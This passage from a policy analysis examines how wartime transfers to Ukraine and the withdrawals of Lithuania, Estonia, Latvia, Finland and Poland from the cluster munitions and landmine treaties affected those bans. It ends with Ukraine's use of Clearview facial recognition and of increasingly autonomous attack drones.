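Rosert's view fits how many states outside the treaty behave. When investigators accused Myanmar of dropping cluster munitions, its government said that its bombs did not meet the treaty's definition, not that it was free to use cluster munitions. Between 2022 and 2025, journalists named Israel, Poland, Romania and Türkiye as possible suppliers of cluster munitions to Ukraine. None of the four had joined the treaty, yet none admitted to a transfer and some vehemently denied it. In 2025 Cambodia asked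 the treaty's members to condemn Thailand for firing the weapons across their shared border, although neither country had joined (Agence Kampuchea Presse, *Cambodia Urges CCM to Condemn Thailand’s Use of Cluster Munitions*).

Some of this behaviour has other explanations. A supplier may deny a shipment because it fears Russia, and Cambodia was under attack and wanted support. Rosert is probably right that the shipments broke a norm, but the norm was weakest among the states most likely to fight a large war, which most needed restraint. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States all refused to give up the weapon.

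### Lithuania leaves

Lithuania had been one of the treaty's strongest supporters. It had never made, stored or used cluster munitions, and in 2015 it was the lead co-sponsor of the first UN resolution promoting the ban. According to Humanity & Inclusion, a charity that helps people injured by these weapons, Lithuania began considering withdrawal in 2023, after the United States started supplying them to Ukraine. Parliament voted to leave on 18 July 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025.

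Lithuania's government gave the United Nations seven reasons for leaving the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It said that no other country in the region had joined the treaty after Lithuania did, and that Lithuania had met its obligations in good faith. Russia had invaded Ukraine and was using cluster munitions widely. Lithuania had reviewed its defences, wanted "a full spectrum of defensive tools", and considered cluster munitions critical to defence and deterrence. It said it would adopt advanced versions with self-destruct features, keep following the laws of war, and help to clear unexploded weapons.

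These reasons do not include the American shipments or Ukraine's use of the weapon. The timing suggests that Washington's decision made withdrawal easier to discuss in Vilnius, but Lithuania also had a pressing reason of its own, since it borders Russia's Kaliningrad region and Belarus and could see how Russia was fighting. Lithuania is therefore weaker evidence than a country that faced no such threat and cited Ukraine as its example. Its withdrawal also shifted the dispute from whether the ban should apply in a particular case to whether there should be a ban at all. Biden's officials had asked for a single exception, while Lithuania said it needed the weapon and left the treaty.

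Other members objected more strongly this time. At least 47 states expressed regret or concern, more than twice as many as had done so over the American transfers. At their meeting in September 2024, the members "deeply regretted" Lithuania's decision to withdraw, urged it to reconsider, and declared that the humanitarian harm of cluster munitions outweighs any perceived military value. The ICRC said that no state had ever left a global humanitarian treaty.

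Lithuania is a small democracy preparing to defend itself against Russia, so the objections show that sympathy does not always silence a ban's supporters. Its open departure gave them something definite to oppose, as Zimmermann and colleagues would have expected. Lithuania was also safer to criticize because it was not at war, its membership gave other members a legal reason to speak, and it is much less powerful than the United States. Even so, Germany, France and Spain, which had all voiced concern over the transfers, are not on the list of 47.

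### Later use, production and sales

Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the latest *Cluster Munition Monitor*. MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026) puts the increase over 2024 at nearly 240 percent. Attacks caused 946 of the 2025 casualties, and leftover bomblets caused 117. Ukraine had 927 of the casualties, or 87 percent.

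Part of that increase may come from the way the campaigners count. Their 2024 total of 314 left out soldiers because reporting on military casualties was unreliable, while the 2025 total includes some people who were not civilians. But civilians made up 87 percent of the 2025 casualties whose status the researchers knew. If the same share holds for the rest, about 925 civilians were killed or hurt in 2025, almost three times as many as the year before.

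Russia was probably responsible for most of the rise. Three reported Russian attacks in the first half of 2025, on Kyiv, Sumy and Dobropillia, killed 76 people and injured 337, though other weapons may have caused some of those casualties. Russia had been firing cluster munitions at Ukrainian cities since 2022, before the United States sent any to Ukraine, so its use did not depend on an American example.

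Other recent uses of cluster munitions are also hard to trace to the Ukraine case. Myanmar's air force began dropping its own cluster bombs in 2022, before the American shipments to Ukraine. Iran fired cluster warheads at Israel repeatedly in 2026. Thailand used cluster munitions against Cambodia in 2025, as it had in the same border area in 2011, and its army said in its defence that it had aimed only at military targets. A Cambodian official, quoted in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026), said that Thai forces had scattered six to seven million bomblets, a figure that comes from the other side in the conflict.

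Production has spread further. The campaigners found evidence of new manufacturing in four countries for their 2025 report and in nine for their 2026 report, including Poland and Romania, which border Ukraine. Mines Action Canada (2026) notes that Israel, whose last known manufacturer had stopped, resumed production under a three-year contract with the Pentagon. The spread may have little to do with a weaker taboo, because the war in Ukraine has made armies more interested in artillery generally. The United States began looking for a replacement cluster shell in 2018, well before the invasion.

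The 2023 decision may have had its clearest effect on later shipments to Ukraine. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress that it was ready to let Türkiye send Ukraine $256 million worth of American-made weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye seeks to transfer US cluster munitions to Ukraine* (2026), the weapons included 70 ballistic missiles, 2,524 rockets and 47,000 artillery shells, which hold more than ten million bomblets in total. The shells alone contain 8.46 million bomblets of a type that has historically failed 6 to 14 percent of the time. If Ukraine fired all the shells, they would leave about 500,000 to 1.2 million duds at those rates.

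The department's notice, which GovInfo published, says that Ukraine wants the weapons as it "resists the Russian invasion" and that it "already possesses munitions of the same or essentially similar type". American officials thus counted the earlier supplies as a reason to approve more. Türkiye's own reason was to spend less on old stock, which a member of the treaty would have had to destroy.

Congress had 15 days to block the deal, but both chambers were in recess (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine purchases 70 ATACMS missiles from Türkiye*, 2026). After the announcement, Ukraine's ambassador in Ankara said talks were still going on (bne IntelliNews, *Ankara ‘incompetence’ exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine*).

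*Türkiye wants to send Ukraine old US-made cluster munitions*, published by Euromaidan Press, objects that blocking the deal would restrain Ukraine but not Russia, because Ukraine depends on partners who can refuse and Russia does not. This is true, and Churchill made much the same complaint about Norwegian neutrality. It is a serious drawback of enforcing a norm through a defender's partners. Russia can also buy from partners, and has fired cluster munitions made in North Korea, but the North Korean government is unlikely to listen to campaigners.

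The Turkish plan also involved companies from Bulgaria, a treaty member. Press reports described a separate Greek plan to send cluster munitions through the Czech Republic, another member, though the campaigners could not confirm that the shipment happened. Together with the shells from Miesau, these cases suggest that the rule is hardest to uphold when members might assist a shipment without owning or firing the weapons.

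### Members, votes and stockpiles

The treaty had 112 members in September 2026, the same number as before Lithuania left. South Sudan joined in August 2023, a month after the first American announcement, and Vanuatu joined in September 2025. Twelve more countries have signed without ratifying.

Growth in the treaty's membership had slowed long before the shipments to Ukraine. Forty states ratified before the treaty took effect in 2010, 46 more by the first review conference in 2015, and ten in the next five years. The only signatory to have ratified since then is Nigeria, in February 2023. The shipments therefore did not cause the slowdown, though they may have made the remaining states harder to persuade.

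The UN General Assembly votes every December on a resolution supporting the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The figures up to 2024 come from the Cluster Munition Coalition, and those for 2025 come from the convention's support unit.

| Year | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 139 | 2 | 39 |
| 2016 | 141 | 2 | 39 |
| 2017 | 142 | 2 | 36 |
| 2018 | 144 | 1 | 38 |
| 2019 | 144 | 1 | 38 |
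| 2020 | 147 | 0 | 38 |
| 2021 | 146 | 1 | 37 |
| 2022 | 144 | 1 | 37 |
| 2023 | 148 | 1 | 36 |
| 2024 | 121 | 1 | 33 |
| 2025 | 138 | 2 | 35 |

Support for the resolution peaked in December 2023, five months after the first American shipment. It fell in 2024 mostly because 38 delegations were absent from the vote. A month earlier, 139 states had supported the same text in committee. The committee vote fell to 131 in 2025, so support seems to have slipped a little since 2023. In 2025 the United States voted against the resolution for the first time, joining Russia. It did so under President Trump, whose administration had not made the original decision to send Ukraine cluster munitions.

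These votes are a poor guide to what governments do in a war. Thailand voted for the resolution in December 2024 and fired cluster munitions into Cambodia seven months later.

Destroying stockpiles is better evidence, because a government has to give something up. Forty-two members have destroyed all the stocks they declared, a total of 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million bomblets. Bulgaria and Slovakia announced in September 2023 that they had finished, the same year that the United States was sending its old cluster shells to Ukraine. Slovakia borders Ukraine, and both countries had inherited weapons from the Soviet era, when Ukraine's army used much of the same equipment.

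The members held their third review conference in Vientiane, Laos, from 14 to 18 September 2026. CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026) reports that they agreed on a new five-year plan. According to the Cambodian official, the conference also strongly condemned any use of cluster munitions by any party. That wording covers Ukraine without naming it, so a government could support both the condemnation and Ukraine's war effort.

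No one has confirmed that a member has used the weapon since 2008, but there is now one serious allegation, against Mali. Cluster munitions were used in the north of the country in May 2026. Mine Action Review, which monitors clearance work, thinks Mali's army may have got them from Africa Corps, the Russian force that supports it. If so, Mali would have broken the treaty, and it would be responsible even if the Russians had fired them.

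## Landmines and the states bordering Russia, 2022 to 2026

Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. By the following February it had also left the Mine Ban Treaty, along with Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland. Ukraine could not lawfully leave during a war, so it declared the treaty suspended. Unlike the United States, which had never promised to give up cluster munitions, all six states had promised never to use anti-personnel mines. Their decisions are therefore the clearest sign so far that states can abandon a ban that legally binds them.

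### What the ban had achieved

When Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022, more than 160 states had joined the Mine Ban Treaty and none had left. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, most of them before the invasion. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that the number of states with land contaminated by anti-personnel mines fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

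The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but for years it behaved much like a member. It used anti-personnel mines only once after the 1990s, in Afghanistan in 2002 (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). It produced no new ones, exported none until 2024 and paid more for mine clearance than any other country.

Compliance was never perfect. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025), from the research arm of the campaign against mines, lists two members that still had stockpiled mines 15 years or more after their deadlines for destroying them. Greece's deadline was in 2008 and Ukraine's was in 2010, so Ukraine still had mines when Russia invaded.

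### Russian and Ukrainian mines

Russia has not joined the treaty, and it has the world's largest stockpile of anti-personnel mines. Its forces have used them extensively in Ukraine. In February 2026 Ukraine's national mine action platform reported that mines and unexploded ordnance might contaminate about 132,000 square kilometres, more than a fifth of the country.

Ukraine has used anti-personnel mines too. In *Legality and Reality*, a brief for ICDS, a defence research centre in Tallinn, Théa Delval and Luca Rogers write that Russian forces mainly scatter mines over large areas, while Ukrainian forces try to predict where the Russians will advance and mine those routes. Delval and Rogers treat Ukraine's mine-laying as something Russia's way of fighting forced on it.

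The campaign's researchers were more cautious about the scale. In 2025 they found increasing signs that Ukraine was using anti-personnel mines but could not tell how many. Drones had apparently dropped some of the mines, according to UN News (2025), and posts on Ukrainian social media suggested that companies and individuals in the country were making them. A separate annual survey of mine clearance called Ukraine's conduct "grave breaches" of the treaty (*Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*).

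### The American shipments

In November 2024, two months before leaving office, President Biden agreed to send Ukraine anti-personnel mines. His administration announced a second transfer in December. The United States had stopped exporting these mines in 1992, and in 2022 Biden had restricted American use of them to the Korean peninsula. Officials called the shipments a "limited exception" to the rule against transfers.

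The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said that Russia was now leading its attacks with soldiers on foot instead of armoured vehicles, and that Ukraine needed something to slow them down. He also said the American mines would be safer than those the Ukrainians were making. The American mines were "non-persistent", which means they destroy themselves or stop working after a set time, usually because a battery runs out.

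The treaty's negotiators knew about self-destructing mines, the heads of the Danish, Finnish, Norwegian and Swedish Red Cross societies wrote in a joint article for the ICRC in 2026. Engineers had developed these mines in the 1960s, and the negotiators included them in the ban because too many failed to shut down, according to the article. A mine that fails in this way is as dangerous to a farmer as any other mine.

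Biden had justified the cluster shells in much the same way, but this time Ukraine was bound by the ban. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) says that Ukraine violated the treaty by accepting the mines. The United States, which was not bound by the treaty, had therefore helped a friendly government break it. The treaty's members held a review conference in Siem Reap, Cambodia, that November, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) describes campaigners protesting there against the American decision.

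American policy has since loosened much further. On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, Donald Trump's defence secretary, cancelled Biden's 2022 policy. His directive allows American forces to use mines anywhere and lets commanders decide when and where to lay non-persistent mines. By early 2026 it was unclear whether the United States was still sending mines to Ukraine.

Biden's exception for Ukraine may have made Hegseth's decision easier, but the decision can be explained without it. In January 2020, two years before the invasion, Trump had already lifted Obama's limits on using mines outside Korea.

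### Ukraine suspends the treaty

On 29 June 2025 President Zelensky announced that he had signed a decree on leaving the treaty. A member that withdraws during a war stays bound until the fighting ends, so in July Ukraine instead notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation.

The treaty has no provision for suspension, so Ukraine had to rely on general international law. Its foreign ministry argued that the present circumstances did not exist when Ukraine signed and ratified the treaty, and could not have been foreseen. Delval and Rogers read this as an appeal to the doctrine of fundamental change of circumstances in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state leave or suspend a treaty if an unforeseen change has radically transformed its remaining obligations. The bar is very high because almost any government that regrets a treaty can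 claim that circumstances have changed.

They think the argument is hard to sustain. Governments wrote the Mine Ban Treaty to restrain armies during wars. The invasion made Ukraine's promise to fight without these mines much harder to keep, but it did not change what Ukraine had promised. The drafters also foresaw that a member at war might want to leave, and wrote a rule to prevent it. Ukraine also cannot claim that Russia broke the treaty first, because Russia never joined it.

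Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch called Zelensky's decree "effectively a symbolic move to gain political cover". Ukraine was already using the mines, so neither the decree nor the suspension gave its army anything new. But seeking legal cover for breaking the rule suggests that the government thought the rule still mattered to somebody. Ukraine also chose suspension, under which the treaty would bind it again after the war. Formally, it disputed only how the ban applied, but it was in effect asking for the wartime exception that the drafters had refused to everyone.

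The other members rejected the suspension at their annual meeting in Geneva in December 2025, which Ukraine did not attend. They declared in the final report that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and invited Ukraine to engage with them further, but took no other action. Delval and Rogers note that another member could try to take Ukraine to court, but would first have to establish that Ukraine owes these obligations to every member, including those its mines have not harmed.

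The members of the Mine Ban Treaty responded more strongly to Ukraine than its friends had over cluster munitions in 2023. They said in writing that Ukraine had misread the law, even though it was fighting off an invasion. This may have been easier because they spoke as a group, so no government had to rebuke Ukraine alone.

### The five withdrawals

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended that their countries leave the treaty. Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April. The parliaments then voted to leave, and each government gave the United Nations six months' notice.

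| State | Vote in parliament, 2025 | Gave notice | Left the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 81 to 1, 4 June | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 66 to 14, 16 April | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 107 to 0, 8 May | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 157 to 18, 19 June | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 413 to 15, 25 June (lower house) | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

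Across the five countries, 824 legislators voted to leave and 48 voted to stay. Human Rights Watch called the parliamentary procedures formal but rushed.

All five governments said they were leaving because of Russia's war. In its notice, Estonia cited the "exceptional circumstances" that the war had created. The four defence ministers said they were sending a message that their countries "can use every necessary measure to defend our territory and freedom". In its proposal to parliament, the Finnish government acknowledged the good the treaty had done and admitted that leaving could damage it. All five governments promised to keep obeying the rest of the laws of war, which still forbid indiscriminate attacks.

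Their plans for the mines vary. When the ministers made their joint recommendation, Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said his country had no plans to develop, stockpile or use anti-personnel mines. The mines have since become part of the concept for the Baltic Defence Line, a belt of bunkers and obstacles up to 50 kilometres deep that the three Baltic states are building along their borders with Russia and Belarus. The three states intend to lay the mines only if fighting starts. Poland has similar ideas for its own border programme, East Shield.

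Finland, Lithuania and Poland also intend to make mines. In October 2026 the Finnish armed forces said they wanted to buy a million from domestic companies, with production starting in 2028 (see also Newdick, 2026, *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*). Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) reports a budget of about 100 million euros, or roughly 100 euros a mine. The army was still asking companies whether they were interested, and thought about half a dozen could make them. Finland had finished destroying a stockpile of the same size in 2015.

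Poland's plans are larger. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) cites the charity Norwegian People's Aid, which says that Poland intends to buy nearly 15 million mines from Polish manufacturers. Poland had destroyed just over a million mines by 2016.

### Whether the mines would help

The best evidence that mines still work comes from the Russian side of the front. After losing more than 6,000 square kilometres in the Kharkiv and Kherson regions in 2022, Russia built a fortified line over 800 kilometres long, with trenches, obstacles and dense minefields. Delval and Rogers say this "Surovikin Line", named after the general who ordered it, played a significant part in stopping Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. Mines slow an advancing army and push it towards places where artillery and drones can hit it. They also wound soldiers, whom others must carry away.

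Delval and Rogers acknowledge, though, that their military discussion covers landmines in general. The treaty bans only anti-personnel mines, so Ukraine and its neighbours were always free to use anti-vehicle mines. Ukraine's tanks and armoured carriers ran into both kinds. Anti-personnel mines probably helped Russia, because they make it more dangerous for engineers to clear anti-vehicle mines by hand. But before leaving the treaty, a government needs to know how much worse Russia would have done without anti-personnel mines, and it cannot learn that from the Surovikin Line.

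*Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, which the Red Cross published in 1996, before the ban existed, reviewed 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. Minefields worked best when troops mapped them, watched them constantly and covered them with fire, but armies in combat seldom managed all three. Dozens of senior officers from many countries endorsed the study's conclusions.

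The study set a demanding standard, since very few weapons decide wars by themselves. A mine that delays an attack by six hours might be valuable to a small country waiting for its allies. Drones have also made it much easier to watch a minefield and fire on anyone caught in it, which weakens one of the study's main objections. But drones can do some of what mines do, because they can find and attack soldiers on foot.

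Statements from the countries leaving the treaty weaken the military case more. Finland's government told parliament in its proposal that the military significance of anti-personnel mines was largely the same as before the country joined the treaty. According to the Nordic Red Cross leaders, military commanders in Estonia and Latvia said publicly, shortly before their countries left, that they did not need these mines. If the war in Ukraine had taught Europe's armies that the mines were indispensable, those commanders should have been among the first to say so. The governments had changed their estimate of how likely they were to need every weapon they could get.

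Supporters of withdrawal can answer that the announcement itself has value. Delval and Rogers argue that a public withdrawal signals to Russia that its neighbours are ready to fight, and complicates its planning even before anyone lays a mine. This is plausible but hard to test, and other preparations could send the same message without endangering civilians.

### The case for staying

The Nordic Red Cross leaders argue that the mines have not changed since governments banned them, and that the victim, whether soldier or child, still sets them off. They add that deep snow and ice make the mines less effective in the far north, which matters for Finland's border as well as Norway's.

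They also answer the complaint that the ban makes it harder to fight beside allies. Armies with different legal obligations have worked together for decades. A country can appoint a "red card holder", an officer who can stop its forces from joining an attack that its laws or government do not allow. Most NATO members still belong to the treaty, including Britain, Germany and Canada.

Raymond Johansen, who leads Norwegian People's Aid, goes further and says that the mines hit almost nobody but civilians. The casualty records cannot support that. They list only 293 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in Ukraine in 2024, which almost certainly leaves out most military casualties. The high proportion of civilians in the global count is good evidence of the harm mines do after a battle, but little evidence of whom they hit during one.

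Some of the critics came from the countries most at risk. The 101 Nobel laureates who warned against leaving the treaty in June 2025 included Lech Wałęsa, the former Polish president, and the Ukrainian human rights lawyer Oleksandra Matviichuk. A group of African states led by South Africa also asked the five governments to reconsider.

Lebanon joined the treaty in 2026 while it was in an armed conflict. The Nordic Red Cross leaders contrast it with European governments that are considering mines from "a safe distance". That is a little unfair to Finland and Poland, where local authorities still receive requests to clear explosives from the Second World War. Lebanon also faces a different enemy, so its choice may not suit Estonia. Still, its decision shows that war does not always turn a government against the ban.

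### A chain of five states

Five neighbours left the landmine ban within two months, which looks like a chain reaction. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" (1978) why such chains are hard to interpret. He imagined a crowd in which each person joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined, and called that number the person's threshold.

Suppose five states belong to a ban, and their thresholds for leaving are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 departures by other members. The first leaves whatever the others do. The second then leaves because one state has left, the third because two have, and so on until all five have left.

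If the second state's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the other four thresholds stay the same, the first state still leaves, but no others follow because each now needs to see at least two departures first. One government became slightly more cautious, and the number of departures fell from five to one. An observer who saw five states leave might conclude that the whole region had turned against the ban, and an observer who saw one leave might call it an exception, although the two groups of governments were almost identical.

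In practice, governments can also talk to each other first. In the second group, with thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4, the chain of departures stopped when states acted separately. If the first four agree to leave together, each knows that three others are going, which is enough for all of them. The fifth state then sees four departures and leaves as well.

The five states could also have left without influencing one another, if Russia's invasion of Ukraine frightened them all so much that their thresholds fell to zero. Copying, coordination and shared fear would all produce the same final tally, so only evidence about how the governments decided can distinguish between them.

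### Copying, coordination or fear of Russia

There is strong evidence that four of the five states coordinated their decisions. Their defence ministers made a joint recommendation before any of them had left the treaty, and the three Baltic states gave notice on the same day. Pevkur said in March 2025 that decisions about the treaty should be based on regional solidarity and coordination. Finland announced its decision within weeks of the joint recommendation, so it may have been following the others, but it had the longest border with Russia of the five, which was reason enough to worry without their example.

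Coordination explains when the five states left the treaty better than it explains why. Fear of Russia was very likely a major reason. Six NATO members border Russia, counting Lithuania and Poland, which border its Kaliningrad region. Five of those six left the treaty, and no other treaty member did.

Delval and Rogers think the five governments left the treaty partly because they had seen that Ukraine, once at war, could not withdraw, and they wanted to leave while they still lawfully could. If they are right, the neighbours learned from Ukraine that the treaty would still bind them after an invasion, rather than that other countries would forgive a defender for using mines.

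This is Delval and Rogers's inference. The governments' public explanations mostly concern Russia, and none of the five is known to have justified leaving by pointing to the American shipments or to Ukraine's own use of mines. Each also had a pressing reason of its own to leave. So although their departures closely followed the shipments, they are poor evidence that excusing one defender leads others to relax their own commitments.

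Other governments' reactions show the sympathy more clearly. At a meeting in Geneva in December 2025, some delegations acknowledged the security concerns of the states leaving the treaty, and the final report expressed only "regret" over the withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. Canada, which led the campaign for the treaty and has troops in Latvia, regretted the withdrawals and blamed Russia for them.

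The treaty's members were firmer with Ukraine, which was under attack, than with five states at peace. If they had acted on sympathy alone, they should have been gentler with Ukraine. The law is the more likely explanation, because the five states had followed the treaty's procedure for leaving, while Ukraine had claimed a power that the treaty does not give it.

The leniency may still do harm outside Europe. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, draws on interviews with fourteen campaigners against various weapons. It says that some European states have tolerated arms transfers to Ukraine more readily than transfers elsewhere, and that parts of the Global South regard this as hypocrisy. The evidence comes from campaigners, who have an interest in the answer, but it fits Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that critics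 turn against a norm itself when they think those who uphold it apply it unfairly.

### Norway stays

As of November 2026, Norway was the only NATO member bordering Russia that had not left the Ottawa Convention. In April 2025 its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, regretted Finland's decision to leave and said Norway would not follow. He argued that if Europeans weakened their commitment, armed groups elsewhere would find it easier to use mines again. In August 2026 Norway promised 580 million kroner to protect civilians from mines and other explosives, according to Counter-IED Report.

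A border with Russia was therefore not enough by itself to make a government leave. But Norway differs from the states that left. Its border is short, remote and Arctic, whereas Finland's runs for about 1,300 kilometres. The Soviet Union attacked Finland and Poland in 1939 and annexed the Baltic states in 1940, but its troops drove the Germans out of Norway's far north in 1944 and then went home. Norway also hosted the conference that adopted the Mine Ban Treaty, led the negotiations on cluster munitions, and is home to one of the world's largest mine clearance charities. Leaving would mean giving up a cause the country has identified with for thirty years.

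Norway differs from the states that left in so many ways that its case alone cannot show which difference mattered. It does suggest that a government's commitment to a ban can keep it in the treaty when its neighbours leave. That commitment can't be relied on, though, since Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty after being one of its strongest supporters.

Members of parliament in Norway, Sweden and Denmark have since called for their countries to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. The Nordic Red Cross leaders attribute these debates to the five withdrawals. In Denmark, opposition parties proposed leaving in December 2025 and called the ban naive in the current situation. The foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, replied that there was "nothing naïve" about wanting an order in which the rules of war apply. A survey for the Danish Red Cross found that 70 per cent of Danes wanted anti-personnel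 mines prohibited.

Denmark and Sweden would be a much better test than Finland or the Baltic states of whether countries copy their neighbours in leaving the treaty. Neither has a land border with Russia to defend, so if they left and cited their neighbours' example, it would be hard to explain the decision by geography. By November 2026 neither had done so.

### Casualties and new use

Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports a 10 per cent increase over 2024. Civilians made up 84 per cent of the casualties whose status was known, and children made up half of the civilian casualties whose age was known.

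The withdrawals did not cause this increase, because the first took effect four days before the year ended. The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the high total to Myanmar's civil war and to Syria. Myanmar had the most casualties, 1,891, but that was 138 fewer than the researchers recorded for 2024. Syria's casualties rose from 1,015 to 1,602 as people returned home after the fall of the Assad government. That increase of 587 equals about nine-tenths of the worldwide rise of 650.

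A better sign of a weakening ban is the number of people harmed by factory-made anti-personnel mines, excluding improvised mines and other leftover explosives. That number tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540, the highest since 2011. Most of the governments known to be using such mines, including Russia's and Myanmar's, had never joined the treaty, and Myanmar's army would have used them without Ukraine's example.

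*Global landmine casualties hit a five-year high, driven by Myanmar, Syria* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026) reports that the *Landmine Monitor 2026* again found both Russia and Ukraine using anti-personnel mines. *Landmines* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) lists new use, production and acquisition of mines among the causes of the year's casualties. Twenty-two members cleared 388 square kilometres of mined land in 2025, 18 per cent less than the year before.

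The treaty had 162 members in November 2026, down from 166 before the withdrawals. Finland's first new mines will leave the factory in 2028 at the earliest, so any casualties from the withdrawals would appear only in later reports, and perhaps only if there is a war.

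## Ukraine's use of facial recognition and autonomous drones, 2022 to 2026

No treaty limits facial recognition or autonomous weapons in war, so Ukraine, unlike the states that wanted landmines, had no ban to break or leave. But its example could persuade other governments that they don't need a rule, or that they would be foolish to accept one.

### Clearview AI's offer

Clearview AI, a New York company, copied billions of photographs of people from websites and social media without their consent. A customer uploads a picture of a face, and the software finds other pictures that seem to show the same person. On 9 March 2022, Italy's privacy regulator announced that it was fining the company 20 million euros. The Japan Times (2022) reported that Ukraine's defence ministry began using the software for free three days later.

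Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, had proposed the arrangement. *Facial Recognition Goes to War* (Hill, 2022) reports that he drafted a letter after the invasion saying that the app "can instantly identify someone just from a photo". Clearview held more than two billion images from VKontakte, a Russian social network, so it was well suited to identifying Russians. It had not offered Russia the same service, according to ZDNet's *Ukraine reportedly adopts Clearview AI to track Russian invaders*.

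IT Pro's *Ukraine given access to Clearview AI's controversial facial recognition tech* lists the main uses as recognizing Russian soldiers, countering misinformation, reuniting families and identifying the dead. An adviser to Clearview said officials could also use the technology to vet people at checkpoints. The Washington Post reported in April 2022 that Ukrainian officials had run more than 8,600 searches. It also reported that IT Army volunteers had used such identifications to notify the families of 582 dead Russians, sometimes sending photographs of the bodies. By November 2023, according to Time, more than 1,500 officials in 18 Ukrainian agencies had access and had identified more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials. These totals don't show how many identifications were correct.

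Privacy International, a British campaign group, urged Clearview to withdraw because soldiers might mistake a civilian for a combatant. *Ukraine’s Defense Ministry Uses Controversial Facial Recognition Software*, a law journal note, cites a US Department of Energy report suggesting that facial recognition may work less well on dead faces. A wrong match at a checkpoint could get a person arrested or shot, and a wrong match on a corpse could lead someone to tell the wrong mother that her son was dead.

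Regulators do not appear to have treated Clearview more leniently because it helped Ukraine. Britain fined it about £7.5 million in May 2022, Greece and France each fined it 20 million euros later that year, and the Netherlands fined it 30.5 million euros in 2024. A tribunal overturned the British fine in 2023 because it thought the regulator lacked jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal disagreed in 2025. In the United States, Clearview settled a lawsuit in May 2022 by agreeing not to sell its face database to most private companies.

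The European Union then made the rule stricter with its AI Act, which governments approved in 2024. The act bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, as Clearview did. It exempts military uses, but that exemption was already in the first draft in April 2021, ten months before the invasion.

Investors valued Clearview at $130 million in 2021 and about $225 million in early 2024. In September 2025, the US immigration enforcement agency signed a $3.75 million contract with it. The publicity from Ukraine may have helped the company, but hundreds of American police forces had used the software before the war, and the immigration agency was already a customer. European regulators have also struggled to collect their fines, mainly because the company has no offices in the EU.

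The restraint on Clearview held up much better in Europe than the criticism of cluster munitions did in 2023, because privacy regulators had a law to enforce and could enforce it without criticizing Ukraine. They were punishing an American company for what it had done to their own residents, whereas a government that objected to the cluster shells had to tell Ukraine's army to do without them.

### How drones came to need their pilots less

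Most Ukrainian attack drones have a pilot, who watches video from the drone's camera and steers by radio. Both armies jam these radio links and the satellite signals that drones use to find their position. Researchers at RUSI, a London defence institute, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, partly because of jamming. Engineers have responded by automating parts of the pilot's job.

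The simplest autonomous function is navigation. A drone that loses its satellite signal can stay on its route by comparing its camera images with stored images of the ground. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 drones that it had smuggled into Russia in lorries. People had chosen the bases months before, and pilots controlled the drones. The service said that drones that lost their signal switched to software and continued along a planned route.

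Software can also keep a drone on its target in the last seconds of an attack. A small drone often loses its radio link as it descends, because hills and buildings block the signal and the target may carry a jammer. The pilot marks a tank on the screen from several hundred metres away. The software then tracks that part of the image and steers the drone into the tank, even if the pilot loses the video feed.

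Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that this kind of software raises the share of drones that hit their targets from between 10 and 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent. An increase from 15 to 75 percent would reduce the number of drones needed for each hit from six or seven to one or two. Yet Bondar reported that only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine acquired in 2024, about 0.5 percent, used AI. The number then grew quickly. In July 2025 the American company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract.

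Choosing the target is much harder, and it is the step that makes a drone an autonomous weapon. The drone searches an area, classifies something in it as a tank, and attacks without a person having selected that target. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said its Scout drone could recognize 64 types of Russian military equipment and had already made such attacks on a small scale. Outsiders have little evidence for this beyond the manufacturer's own account. Ukrainian military intelligence has made similar claims about a Russian drone, the V2U, and it also has reasons to exaggerate.

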